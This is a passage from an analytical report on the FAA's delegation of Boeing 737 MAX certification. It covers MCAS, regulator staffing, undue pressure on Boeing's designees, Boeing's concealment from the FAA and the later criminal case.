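The totals differ slightly, probably because Boeing and the FAA added and combined plans over time. The last row of the table does not mean that the FAA had withdrawn from the project. The agency had also kept 52% of the flight test plans at first, and its own pilots continued testing the aircraft until February 2017.

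The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure than the Special Committee that the FAA normally let companies accept certification plans on its behalf. It had the impression that this was uncommon, although it had not looked thoroughly at companies other than Boeing.

The committee contradicts itself on whether the FAA kept approval of MCAS. It first states that the FAA retained approval of the flight control system, including MCAS, "through the end" of the process, but then says that the FAA delegated the task after several years of review. The other evidence supports the second statement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA first retained the safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated them. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) places the handover late in the process. Fierce Electronics'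 *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the 87 per cent delegated by 2016 included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA therefore gave up the approval at some point in 2016, before the process ended.

The FAA engineer who recommended the handover had reviewed Boeing's safety assessment. He told the inspector general that he did not know at the time that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The assessment described an earlier, weaker version, and his recommendation was reasonable for that version.

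Flight tests gave Boeing and the FAA another chance to find the fault. According to the Special Committee, they flew the aircraft with MCAS working properly and with MCAS inoperative. These tests could show whether the software worked and whether the aircraft was manageable without it, but not what happened when MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have. The FAA did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error. Some of the last tests, in late 2016, used an older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating the software.

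The FAA issued the amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. It first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, and several of its certification engineers said they had not had a full picture of the software before then. When the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, Boeing was working on a redesign that it aimed to finish by 12 April 2019.

### Where each chance was missed

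Several of these failures belong to more than one level, and some have nothing to do with delegation.

| Missed chance | Level of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing presented MCAS as a small modification | Boeing's conduct; the US arrangement | Boeing chose the description, and the FAA relied on applicants to say what was significant |
| The review left out the sensors that could trigger MCAS | None of the four | The gap was in the Changed Product Rule |
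| Boeing assumed a four-second response | None of the four; Boeing's conduct | The figure came from FAA guidance, but Boeing kept back the 10-second result |
| Boeing took credit for a rare flight condition | Boeing's conduct; FAA oversight | Boeing misapplied the guidance, and the FAA did not object |
| Hazard information reached the FAA late | The US arrangement | The certification process allowed it |
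| Boeing did not update the documents in 2016 | Boeing's conduct | Only Boeing could have done so |
| FAA test pilots knew of the change and FAA engineers did not | FAA oversight | The information was already inside the agency |
| The FAA delegated approval without knowing the current design | FAA oversight; Boeing's conduct | The FAA did not check, and Boeing had not told the engineer |
| Boeing's unit approved MCAS with an outdated assessment | The US arrangement, or the principle of delegation | The unit held the final approval, inside a company that knew about the change |

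Only the last row counts directly against the principle of delegation. The main advantage of using a manufacturer's staff is supposed to be their better access to information, and the members of Boeing's unit worked for the company that had the newest requirements and the revised hazard assessment. Either they did not have that information, which would be a failure of communication, or they had it and did not stop the approval, which might be a failure of independence. The chronology alone does not show which it was.

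Most of the other failures had already occurred when the FAA gave up responsibility for approving the software. The agency's own engineers had been responsible from the beginning, but they had too few experienced people for the work and misunderstood the software throughout. It is hard to blame delegation for a misunderstanding that existed before the FAA handed over the approval.

### Would more FAA involvement have produced a safer design?

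The Joint Authorities Technical Review stated its "belief" that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that improved safety. The team listed this among its findings, which it defined as conclusions drawn from evidence, but its wording here is noticeably softer than elsewhere in the report.

According to the team, if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper on the new use of the stabiliser. Further analysis would then probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The software's faults were fairly plain once the FAA examined it properly. The FAA's (2022) summary of the review that followed the crashes lists the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as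 safety issues. Engineers could have recognised before the crashes that one sensor was a weak basis for moving the stabiliser, and Boeing's own instructions for safe design called for removing a hazard before relying on pilots to deal with it.

There are reasons for caution. The team consisted largely of regulators, who may overestimate what regulators can catch. It is also unclear what "involvement" means, since the FAA was formally involved for years. And FAA engineers would have applied the FAA's own guidance, including the assumption about response times.

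Even when FAA specialists found a fault in the 737 MAX, the design did not necessarily change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff describe a dispute over whether fragments from a disintegrating engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without altering the design, and at least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree. An expert panel sided with the specialists in January 2017. FAA management still approved the design, against the advice of at least 18 officials, 13 of them technical experts. This is a single case, which the House staff chose to illustrate bias towards Boeing. But Boeing did not have to fix the problem even though the FAA had not delegated the decision and its engineers understood the fault.

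The team's belief is plausible if the FAA had the full facts about MCAS and managers willing to act on them. It is a much weaker argument for the agency keeping the approval, because an FAA engineer who kept it in late 2016 and continued to rely on Boeing's documents would still have been assessing the high-speed version of MCAS.

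## Could the FAA and Boeing's designees act as checks?

Delegation has two safeguards against a manufacturer approving its own mistakes. The regulator supervises the work it hands over, and the employees who do that work can refuse to approve a design. On the 737 MAX, the FAA had too few experienced engineers to supervise Boeing's unit closely, and many of the unit members who answered a company survey worried about pressure. American rules allowed most of the weaknesses in the arrangement, with the main exception of undue pressure, which they forbade.

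### Forty-five people for 1,500

The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA and 45 in the FAA's Boeing oversight office, or about 33 people at Boeing for each FAA employee. The FAA office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The review team could not establish how experienced the other 18 were, but understood that some might be in their first jobs. Training new engineers also takes up senior engineers' time.

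The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported figures close to these, with 42 employees in the FAA office in a June 2020 timeline and 47 in a February 2021 audit.

| Count | People in Boeing's ODA | FAA office staff | FAA engineers | ODA people per FAA employee | ODA people per FAA engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | about 1,500 | 45 | 24 | 33 | 63 |
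| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 | about 1,500 | 42 | 23 | 36 | 65 |
| Department of Transportation OIG, February 2021 | about 1,500 | 47 | 25 | 32 | 60 |

Ordinary turnover could explain the differences in staff numbers. The auditors also included technical project managers in the 25 engineers in the last row but not in the 23 in the row above.

The Special Committee counted 1,399 unit members, about 100 fewer than the other reviews. It counted only members, while the technical review gave a round number for everyone who staffed the ODA, which may include administrators. Using 1,399 with the technical review's FAA figures lowers the ratios slightly, to 31 members for each FAA employee and 58 for each FAA engineer. The fairest comparison is probably between Boeing's 1,004 unit members in engineering and the FAA engineers in the office, a ratio of 42 to 1.

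None of these ratios proves that the office was too small. Delegation is meant to let a few officials supervise many designees. Unit members also do ordinary company work, and FAA test pilots and specialists from other offices worked on the 737 MAX too.

The workload is better evidence. The office was responsible for the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787, and had two technical staff for each programme. Some were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness. In late 2013 the FAA was keeping 59 of the 737 MAX's certification plans for itself, about 30 for each of the two 737 staff if they had no help. The FAA as a whole also had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, although the danger of MCAS depended on how pilots would react to it.

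The review team wrote only that 24 engineers "may not be sufficient" for the work, but it recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that a shortage wouldn't limit which work it kept for itself. The FAA is supposed to delegate according to risk, novelty and trust in the applicant. If it delegates work because it has nobody to do it, those criteria no longer determine what it delegates.

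Boeing broke no rule by having far more staff than its regulator. The FAA and Congress were responsible for the size of the FAA's office, and Congress was telling the agency to delegate more. In 2015, the inspector general had warned that the FAA lacked a sound way to determine how many people it needed to oversee ODAs.

### One office with two jobs

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the office's engineers still had trouble balancing certification work on retained items with supervising Boeing's unit. Gates quotes the auditors as blaming a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

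Auditing would suffer, because a manufacturer will complain about a late approval that delays its aircraft but has no reason to mention a late audit, which delays nothing.

Three unions representing FAA engineers, inspectors and other staff made a similar complaint in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff, the unions told the head of the Aircraft Certification Service that the office was focused on "meeting Boeing certification needs" and put few resources into oversight. They objected to a planned reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. The FAA would rely more on audits after approval, which the unions thought unlikely to find unsafe features. By then, airlines might already be flying large numbers of the aircraft.

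The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, and the reorganisation took effect only after the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. Still, the FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until one of the aircraft had crashed in service.

Delegating more work did not necessarily reduce the office's workload. Each time a plan passed to Boeing, the engineers had less to approve but more to supervise, and because they had not worked on the design, they knew less about it. The technical review team thought the engineers might therefore have lacked the insight to assess compliance.

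Separating supervision from certification would not obviously help, because supervisors who never certified anything would have even less technical knowledge. The team asked for more experienced engineers and more direct FAA involvement in safety-critical areas, not for a second office. It held that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" as long as the FAA is adequately engaged.

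The team also noted that the office had required corrective actions from Boeing's ODA since 2009. It recommended that the FAA search these ten years of records for recurring problems. The FAA still needed this advice in 2019, which suggests that it had been treating the problems one at a time.

### Boeing's employees, acting for the FAA

Boeing chose, paid and supervised the unit members. During the 737 MAX's development, the unit's lead administrator was Beth Pasztor, vice president for safety, security and compliance at Boeing's commercial aircraft division. Unit members therefore answered to the FAA through a Boeing executive.

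A former Boeing safety engineer served as an individual designee before the ODA and then as a unit member. In a Seattle Times interview that the House staff cite, the engineer said individual designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there", the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, but the ODA did change designees' incentives by making their authority depend mainly on Boeing's opinion of their work rather than the FAA's.

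The FAA could still remove a designee who performed badly, but it seldom did. In one case that did not involve Boeing, the agency became concerned about an engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001.

FAA officials had reason to doubt the independence of the unit's leaders before the 737 MAX was certified. By 2015 the agency had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, on matters ranging from misshapen fasteners to tools left inside aircraft. According to the House staff, the investigations found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had been representing Boeing. In the settlement, Boeing promised that the people in the ODA's top two positions "will not advocate" for the company. The promise mostly spelled out an existing obligation, since the regulations already required Boeing to keep members' other duties from interfering with their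 work for the FAA.

Some unit members also approved their own work. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, quotes the inspector general's finding that in some instances an engineer "worked on a particular design and then approved the design" as a unit member. FAA and Boeing representatives confirmed this in interviews.

Letting engineers approve their own designs has some merit, since they may know the part better than anyone, and expertise is the main reason for delegating to manufacturers at all. But an engineer who overlooks a hazard while designing a part is likely to overlook it again when approving it. This matters most for a fault like the one in MCAS, where the software did what its designers intended but their assumptions were wrong.

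The auditors described a possible conflict of duties rather than a breach, and recommended that the FAA look into it. The problem may not have been unique to Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a GE engineer who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the tests. The regulations prohibited conflicting duties in general terms, but they seem to have left companies considerable room to decide what counted as a conflict.

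### Undue pressure

The rules on undue pressure were clearer. FAA policy required companies to let unit members work without pressure from other parts of the organisation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found "signs of undue pressure" on Boeing's engineering members, and suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause. The FAA's Boeing oversight office had interviewed members and required the company to correct the problem. According to Gates, the inspector general later cited documented cases in which managers pressed members to approve something "without sufficient time to perform a review".

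The best-known evidence is Boeing's survey of its unit members. Boeing set out the results in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave them to the House Committee. Of the members who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The House staff describe the 39% both as members who perceived potential undue pressure and, in their list of findings, as members who "had experienced" it, which is a stronger claim. The percentages also apply only to those who answered, so they don't establish how many of the roughly 1,500 people in the ODA felt pressured. The House staff did not investigate any other company's ODA, so they had nothing to compare Boeing with.

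Even with these reservations, the second figure is worrying. A company can deal with pressure if employees report it, but nearly three in ten respondents worried about reporting it. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, its general manager, told the House staff that they knew of the survey, but neither thought undue pressure was a significant issue.

After the crashes, the FAA ran its own survey at Boeing. It told the company in a 2021 letter that 35% of those surveyed had raised concerns or described experiences suggesting that the environment "does not support independence", according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*. The FAA also thought Boeing's culture was discouraging members from communicating openly. Boeing said it took the matter "with the utmost seriousness" and was working to improve its processes, Stars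 and Stripes (2021) reported.

The fall from 39% to 35% is not evidence of progress, because the two surveys measured different things. The problem clearly continued after the crashes and a change in the law. As late as 2024, unit members told an expert panel reviewing Boeing for the FAA that they were unsure Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

#### The penalties

Under the 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve over five years. In November 2018, shortly after the Lion Air crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA began a formal action over pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA rejected the reply. The agency opened two more investigations into possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

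At the end of December 2020, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases, according to HSToday. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its ODA improperly and interfered with its members. The other involved quality control and pressure over an airworthiness inspection. The FAA also collected $5.4 million of the penalties deferred under the 2015 agreement. Fierce Electronics attributes this to missed targets and to managers who gave too little priority to complying with FAA regulations.

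Only the $1.21 million was specifically for interference. Boeing made a gross profit of nearly $20 billion in 2018, by the House staff's figures, so it would have earned that sum in about half an hour. A fine can matter for reasons other than its size, such as bad publicity or the threat of losing delegation, but this one was too small to change the finances of an aircraft programme. The 2020 law allowed larger penalties.

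The FAA had also been moving away from penalties in general. In 2015 it adopted a policy of dealing with more violations through measures such as counselling and training. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. It also found that the FAA had not worked out whether the new policy was achieving its goals, so the fall does not show that manufacturers were behaving better.

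Boeing settled these cases, so the allegations of interference were never proven. But several sources, including Boeing employees, support them. If they are true, Boeing broke the rules, and the FAA knew enough to act before the 737 MAX entered service. The FAA's enforcement was still weak several years later. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the inspector general found the FAA had not made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure.

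### Getting a concern to the FAA

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members had to try to settle a question inside the ODA before taking it to the FAA. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance that the agency had already documented. Afterwards the member had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. A member who thought that an approved method missed a hazard would have had trouble raising it under this exception.

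The review team thought these layers "may prevent" free communication, and recommended that unit members be able to speak to FAA experts without fear of reprisal. The barriers came partly from the design of the ODA system. According to the House staff, the system was partly meant to reduce the number of questions that unit members sent to FAA experts, and Boeing's managers and advisers filtered those questions.

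The FAA also had to approve Boeing's ODA manual. The manuals of the other companies that the team looked at were self-contained, but Boeing's referred to other internal procedures. When the FAA approved it, the agency may therefore have learned little about how members were expected to behave in practice.

The House staff found several cases in which unit members knew something important about the 737 MAX and the FAA did not hear of it from them:

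- In 2016 a member questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.
- A member asked what a false angle-of-attack reading would do to MCAS, and colleagues largely dismissed the question.
- Several members knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic.
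- In 2017 a member knew that a cockpit alert, meant to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the aircraft.

These cases help explain why Boeing's unit approved the software. At least some of its members had information that should have raised doubts. In two of the cases they did raise doubts, but they accepted Boeing's answers as final when they could have treated them as evidence for the FAA to judge. This is a failure of independence, though a less dramatic one than a manager ordering an engineer to sign something.

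No specific rule required the unit members to tell the FAA, as the House staff acknowledged, and the FAA's handling of the faulty alert supports this. The agency maintained that the alert had to work because it was part of the approved design, even though no safety regulation required it. But it took no action against the unit members. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, said Boeing had followed its approved process for dealing with such faults, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen to the inspector general. The two congressmen were dissatisfied with the FAA's response, but it shows that a unit member could know about a defect, not tell the FAA, and still have done the job correctly.

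With a reporting requirement, FAA engineers could, for example, have compared the question about repeated activation with the 10-second result and asked why Boeing was assuming four seconds. But they might have accepted Boeing's explanations too, so the requirement would not have guaranteed a safer aircraft.

Some members doubted that the FAA understood even the material it received. In February 2016 one complained in an email that some Boeing groups gave the agency detailed plans for testing and certification while others gave none. The member had "no confidence" that the FAA understood what it was accepting or rejecting, and called the situation a "crisis in confidence".

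### When FAA specialists objected

FAA managers could still stop a concern that had reached the agency's specialists. Managers have the right to overrule specialists, and sometimes they should, since a specialist can easily exaggerate the importance of one hazard. Formal disagreements are also fairly rare. The House staff chose three disputes in which FAA managers favoured Boeing, so the cases cannot show how often managers did so.

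The earliest case involved the lithium batteries on the 787, which were more likely to catch fire than older types. In 2007 the FAA set nine special conditions for installing them. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which concluded that the aircraft would meet the special conditions without one. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated, producing smoke and fire, and the FAA grounded the aircraft, then required a container vented to the outside.

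Ali Bahrami, who had headed the office that certified the 787, told accident investigators that the FAA had known about the hazards. Given what was known at the time, he said, "We did the best we could under the circumstances". Boeing's chief engineer on the aircraft called the certification of the battery "very rigorous". But the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had failed to notice. The FAA had to write the special conditions itself, but no rule prevented its managers from letting Boeing judge whether a design met them.

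The concern behind the dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cable dated back to 1989, when fragments from an engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, which crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. Eight years later, when the FAA was certifying the previous generation of the 737, it warned Boeing that more powerful or new engines would require another look at how well the flight controls were protected. The 737 MAX had new engines. When the FAA accepted the design over its specialists' objections, the responsible manager said the agency had considered their recommendations and followed all its rules, orders and procedures. This did not address the specialists' complaint, which was about safety. Collins, whose testimony is also a main source for this dispute, was not a neutral witness, because he sat on the board that sided with the specialists.

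FAA employees widely believed industry had too much influence. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

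The survey has limits. Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees replied, about 25%, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. All the respondents knew about the crashes. The results were mixed. 69% of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% agreed that they did not report concerns because the concerns would not be addressed. Some people must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they were not afraid to speak but thought it pointless.

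Pressure from Boeing may also have affected the FAA's own tests. In December 2020, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that the company had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

The last of the House staff's cases began in late 2018, when Boeing decided to remove copper foil from part of the 787's wings. The wings are largely carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, and the foil spread the current from a lightning strike so that it would not ignite the fuel inside. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing oversight office rejected it because of the risk of a fuel tank igniting. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision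 a week later.

One FAA official believed Boeing was gaming the system by building the wings first, so that managers would hesitate to make it scrap them. Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, replied that manufacturers "can produce anything they want" but cannot deliver it without approval, so Boeing had taken only a financial risk. He also said he had not heard of the dispute until the House Committee raised it in November 2019. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change, and the House staff did not show that Boeing had broken any rule. But Boeing's financial risk also put pressure on the FAA, because each set of wings it built raised the cost of a refusal.

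The argument inside the FAA continued after the reversal. In June 2019 an employee objected in a memo that managers were handing the safety assessment to Boeing only because the agency could not keep up with the company's delivery dates. If that was correct, the FAA was leaving Boeing to assess a hazard that the FAA's own engineers considered serious because the agency lacked the staff to assess it in time.

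## Did Boeing mislead the FAA, and would candour have been enough?

Boeing has admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. House Committee staff found that it also kept other important facts from regulators, airlines and flight crews. If this concealment caused the crashes, delegated certification might have worked with a more honest manufacturer. But the FAA had never delegated the decision that the pilots distorted, and it let the 737 MAX fly for four months after it learned what MCAS could do.

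### What Boeing kept back

Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the 737 MAX as very similar to its predecessor. When pilots move to a new version of an aircraft, the FAA decides how much training they need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B is usually a computer course, and Level D generally requires a full flight simulator. Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the possible cost at between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

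In November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator test. This was more than three years before Boeing extended the software to low speeds, so the company had reason to worry about pilots' reactions even with the original version. Boeing recorded the result in at least six revisions of an internal document between July 2015 and June 2018, and at least four unit members knew about it. Boeing told the House staff that it had found no record of giving any of these revisions to the FAA and that no rule had required it to.

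Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, said he first heard of the test while preparing for his interview with the House staff in May 2020. He played it down, saying he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, gave a similar answer when DeFazio asked whether the agency had known of the result. The House staff rightly objected that a trained test pilot had tried to intervene and had been too slow. A single simulator run cannot show how often airline pilots would fail, but this one was a good reason to do more.

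On 30 March 2016, hours after Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed, and the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House staff could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request, though the timing looks suspicious. Later evidence suggests that Forkner had not, since he apparently did not discover until November that the redesigned MCAS operated at low speed.

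Boeing's own managers did not know some of what the company failed to tell the FAA. Teal told the House staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Not knowing this was a serious failing in a chief project engineer, but it is different from concealing it from the FAA.

The broken sensor alert is the clearest case of Boeing keeping quiet about a known fault. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. A unit member agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

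| What Boeing knew | Who knew | Who was not told | Was there a duty to tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test pilot had responded too slowly to MCAS (2012) | At least four unit members, but not Teal, by his account | The FAA, airlines and pilots, as far as the House staff could find | No specific rule required it |
| MCAS worked at low speed (2016) | Teal and Leverkuhn; Forkner from November 2016 | The FAA group that set pilot training | Yes, as Boeing later admitted |
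| The sensor alert did not work on most aircraft (2017) | At least one unit member | The FAA and airlines, until after the Lion Air crash | The FAA said the alert had to work, but took no action |
| MCAS existed | Boeing and the FAA | Most 737 MAX pilots | The FAA had approved leaving it out of the manual |

The House staff called this a "culture of concealment". The evidence supports the charge that Boeing repeatedly chose not to disclose information when doing so might be expensive. It does not show that Boeing broke the law each time, and the FAA had consented in the last case.

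### The criminal case

The US government prosecuted Boeing over only one of these matters, the low-speed version of MCAS. In January 2021 it charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years if Boeing met certain conditions. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* includes a statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true.

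According to the statement, Boeing's technical pilots told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. This was correct at the time. The redesign then widened MCAS's activation range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). The group did not know about this change when it provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

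On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. The agreement calls him "Boeing Employee-1", but his job and career match Forkner's. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. Up to this point the messages describe an honest mistake and a failure of communication inside Boeing.

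But neither man corrected the mistake. When an FAA employee asked about the simulator session, the chief technical pilot kept the discovery to himself. Two days after the session, the group sent Boeing a draft of its report on pilot training, which determined what manufacturers had to put in manuals and training material. Boeing struck out a reference to MCAS, saying the software operated "outside normal operating envelope". In January 2017 the chief technical pilot asked again for the reference to be removed. The group published its report that July. It specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

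Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, less whatever Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the families of those killed. The remaining $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, equal to Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. The penalty therefore only offset the gain from the offence, although the law would have allowed twice as much.

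Prosecutors charged Forkner separately, and in March 2022 a federal jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud. The verdict is consistent with Boeing's admission that it deceived the FAA, because the counts concerned an alleged scheme to defraud airlines of money. Still, there is reason for caution about the government's account, since Boeing accepted it to avoid a trial and the only trial over these events ended in an acquittal. The dates and wording of the messages are solid evidence, but the pilots' intentions are less certain.

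#### Two pilots or a whole company?

The Department of Justice and the House staff disagreed about how far the wrongdoing went. In the 2021 agreement, the department said that the misconduct was not pervasive, that it did not involve many employees and that senior management did not facilitate it. It decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. The House staff thought the problem extended throughout the company, but they were judging the whole programme, while the department was describing one offence. The House staff have the better evidence about the programme as a whole, because Forkner's team had nothing to do with the faulty alert and the simulator result stayed in engineering documents for years.

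In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. It found that the company had failed to build a compliance programme that could prevent and detect fraud, and in particular had not connected that programme well enough with its safety and quality work.

The government still decided against a trial. The Department of Justice signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that under the agreement Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant. Judge Reed O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to refuse, even though the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the flying public, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

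Families of the victims appealed, but three Fifth Circuit judges ruled on 31 March 2026 that the department had respected the families' rights and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported that the court declined in May to rehear the case. Boeing therefore has no conviction for deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX, although the government can revive the charge if the company breaks the new agreement.

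#### Did the deception cause the crashes?

The litigation gave some support to the view that Boeing's deception led to the deaths. The Justice Department at first argued that the people killed were not legally victims of Boeing's crime. The law defines a crime victim as someone the offence "directly and proximately harmed", so when O'Connor held in 2023 that the department was mistaken, he implied that the deception led to the deaths. The Fifth Circuit went further in its summary of the background, attributing the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

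The best case for blaming Boeing is that if its technical pilots had told the truth in November 2016, the FAA group would probably have kept MCAS in its report, airlines would have had to tell their pilots about it, and the crews might have recognised what was happening. An earlier Lion Air flight gives this some support. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same malfunction, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the electric trim, and they landed safely.

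Yet that pilot saved the aircraft without any training on MCAS, which almost no airline pilot had heard of, so the episode also suggests that luck and an extra observer mattered. The courts were ruling on the families' rights, and there was no trial about the causes of the crashes. Pilots' unfamiliarity with MCAS is only part of the explanation, because the software would still have pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor even if pilots had known about it.

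### Boeing's answer

On 30 January 2019, between the two crashes, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for removing MCAS from the training manual were still "valid". It said that adding the software did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety", and proposed Level A training. By January 2021, Boeing had accepted responsibility for deceiving the FAA group and promised not to contradict the agreed facts.

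When the inspector general published the full assessment of the certification in February 2021, Boeing (2021) thanked the office for its recommendations and did not dispute the findings. It said it had "cooperated fully and extensively" with the review and pointed to its new safety management system, organisational changes and new ways for employees to report concerns. The Department of Justice, by contrast, found that Boeing had hindered its criminal investigation for the first six months, and gave the company only partial credit for cooperating later.

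The department accepted that Boeing had made substantial reforms. All its engineers now reported through the chief engineer instead of the business units, and the board had a permanent committee on aerospace safety. Boeing's lawyer later told the appeals court that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes and had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve, according to The Republic. The department's 2024 finding gives some reason to doubt that description.

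The most useful point in Boeing's favour comes from the government's own account. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS now worked at low speed, but the training group never heard this.

### The FAA had not delegated the decision

Before an American airline can fly a new aircraft, the FAA must decide whether the design is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. Delegation applies to the first decision, but the second belonged to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose members were FAA employees with their own managers. The group compared the new aircraft with the old one, set the training level and published the report itself.

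The Boeing pilots who deceived the group were not acting for the FAA. They belonged to a Boeing team that supplied the group with information and was separate from the Boeing staff who dealt with airworthiness. This was therefore an ordinary case of a company misleading its regulator, and the regulator made the wrong decision using its own staff and full legal authority.

So the admitted crime is poor evidence against delegation. It is also a reason not to simply return work to the government, because FAA employees depended on Boeing for facts about the aircraft just as unit members did, and arguably more, since unit members could at least ask the engineers in person.

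Direct regulation did have one advantage that the FAA failed to use. Its airworthiness staff could have told the training group about the redesign, which would have exposed the deception. Even within the airworthiness side, the FAA's test pilots did not pass the information to its safety engineers. Boeing's pilots had a duty to tell the truth regardless, but their deception succeeded partly because the FAA had divided its work between offices that did not share what they knew.

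This does not clear the delegated side of the certification. The deception of the training group cannot explain why Boeing's unit approved MCAS with an out-of-date safety assessment. A member of that unit, acting for the FAA, had also agreed to Boeing's 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of the speed trim system and so tell the FAA less about it.

### What the FAA did once it knew

The months between the two crashes are close to a natural experiment on whether candour would have been enough. The FAA can plausibly blame the decisions it made before the first crash, in October 2018, on missing information. After that crash it knew the essentials and still let the 737 MAX fly.

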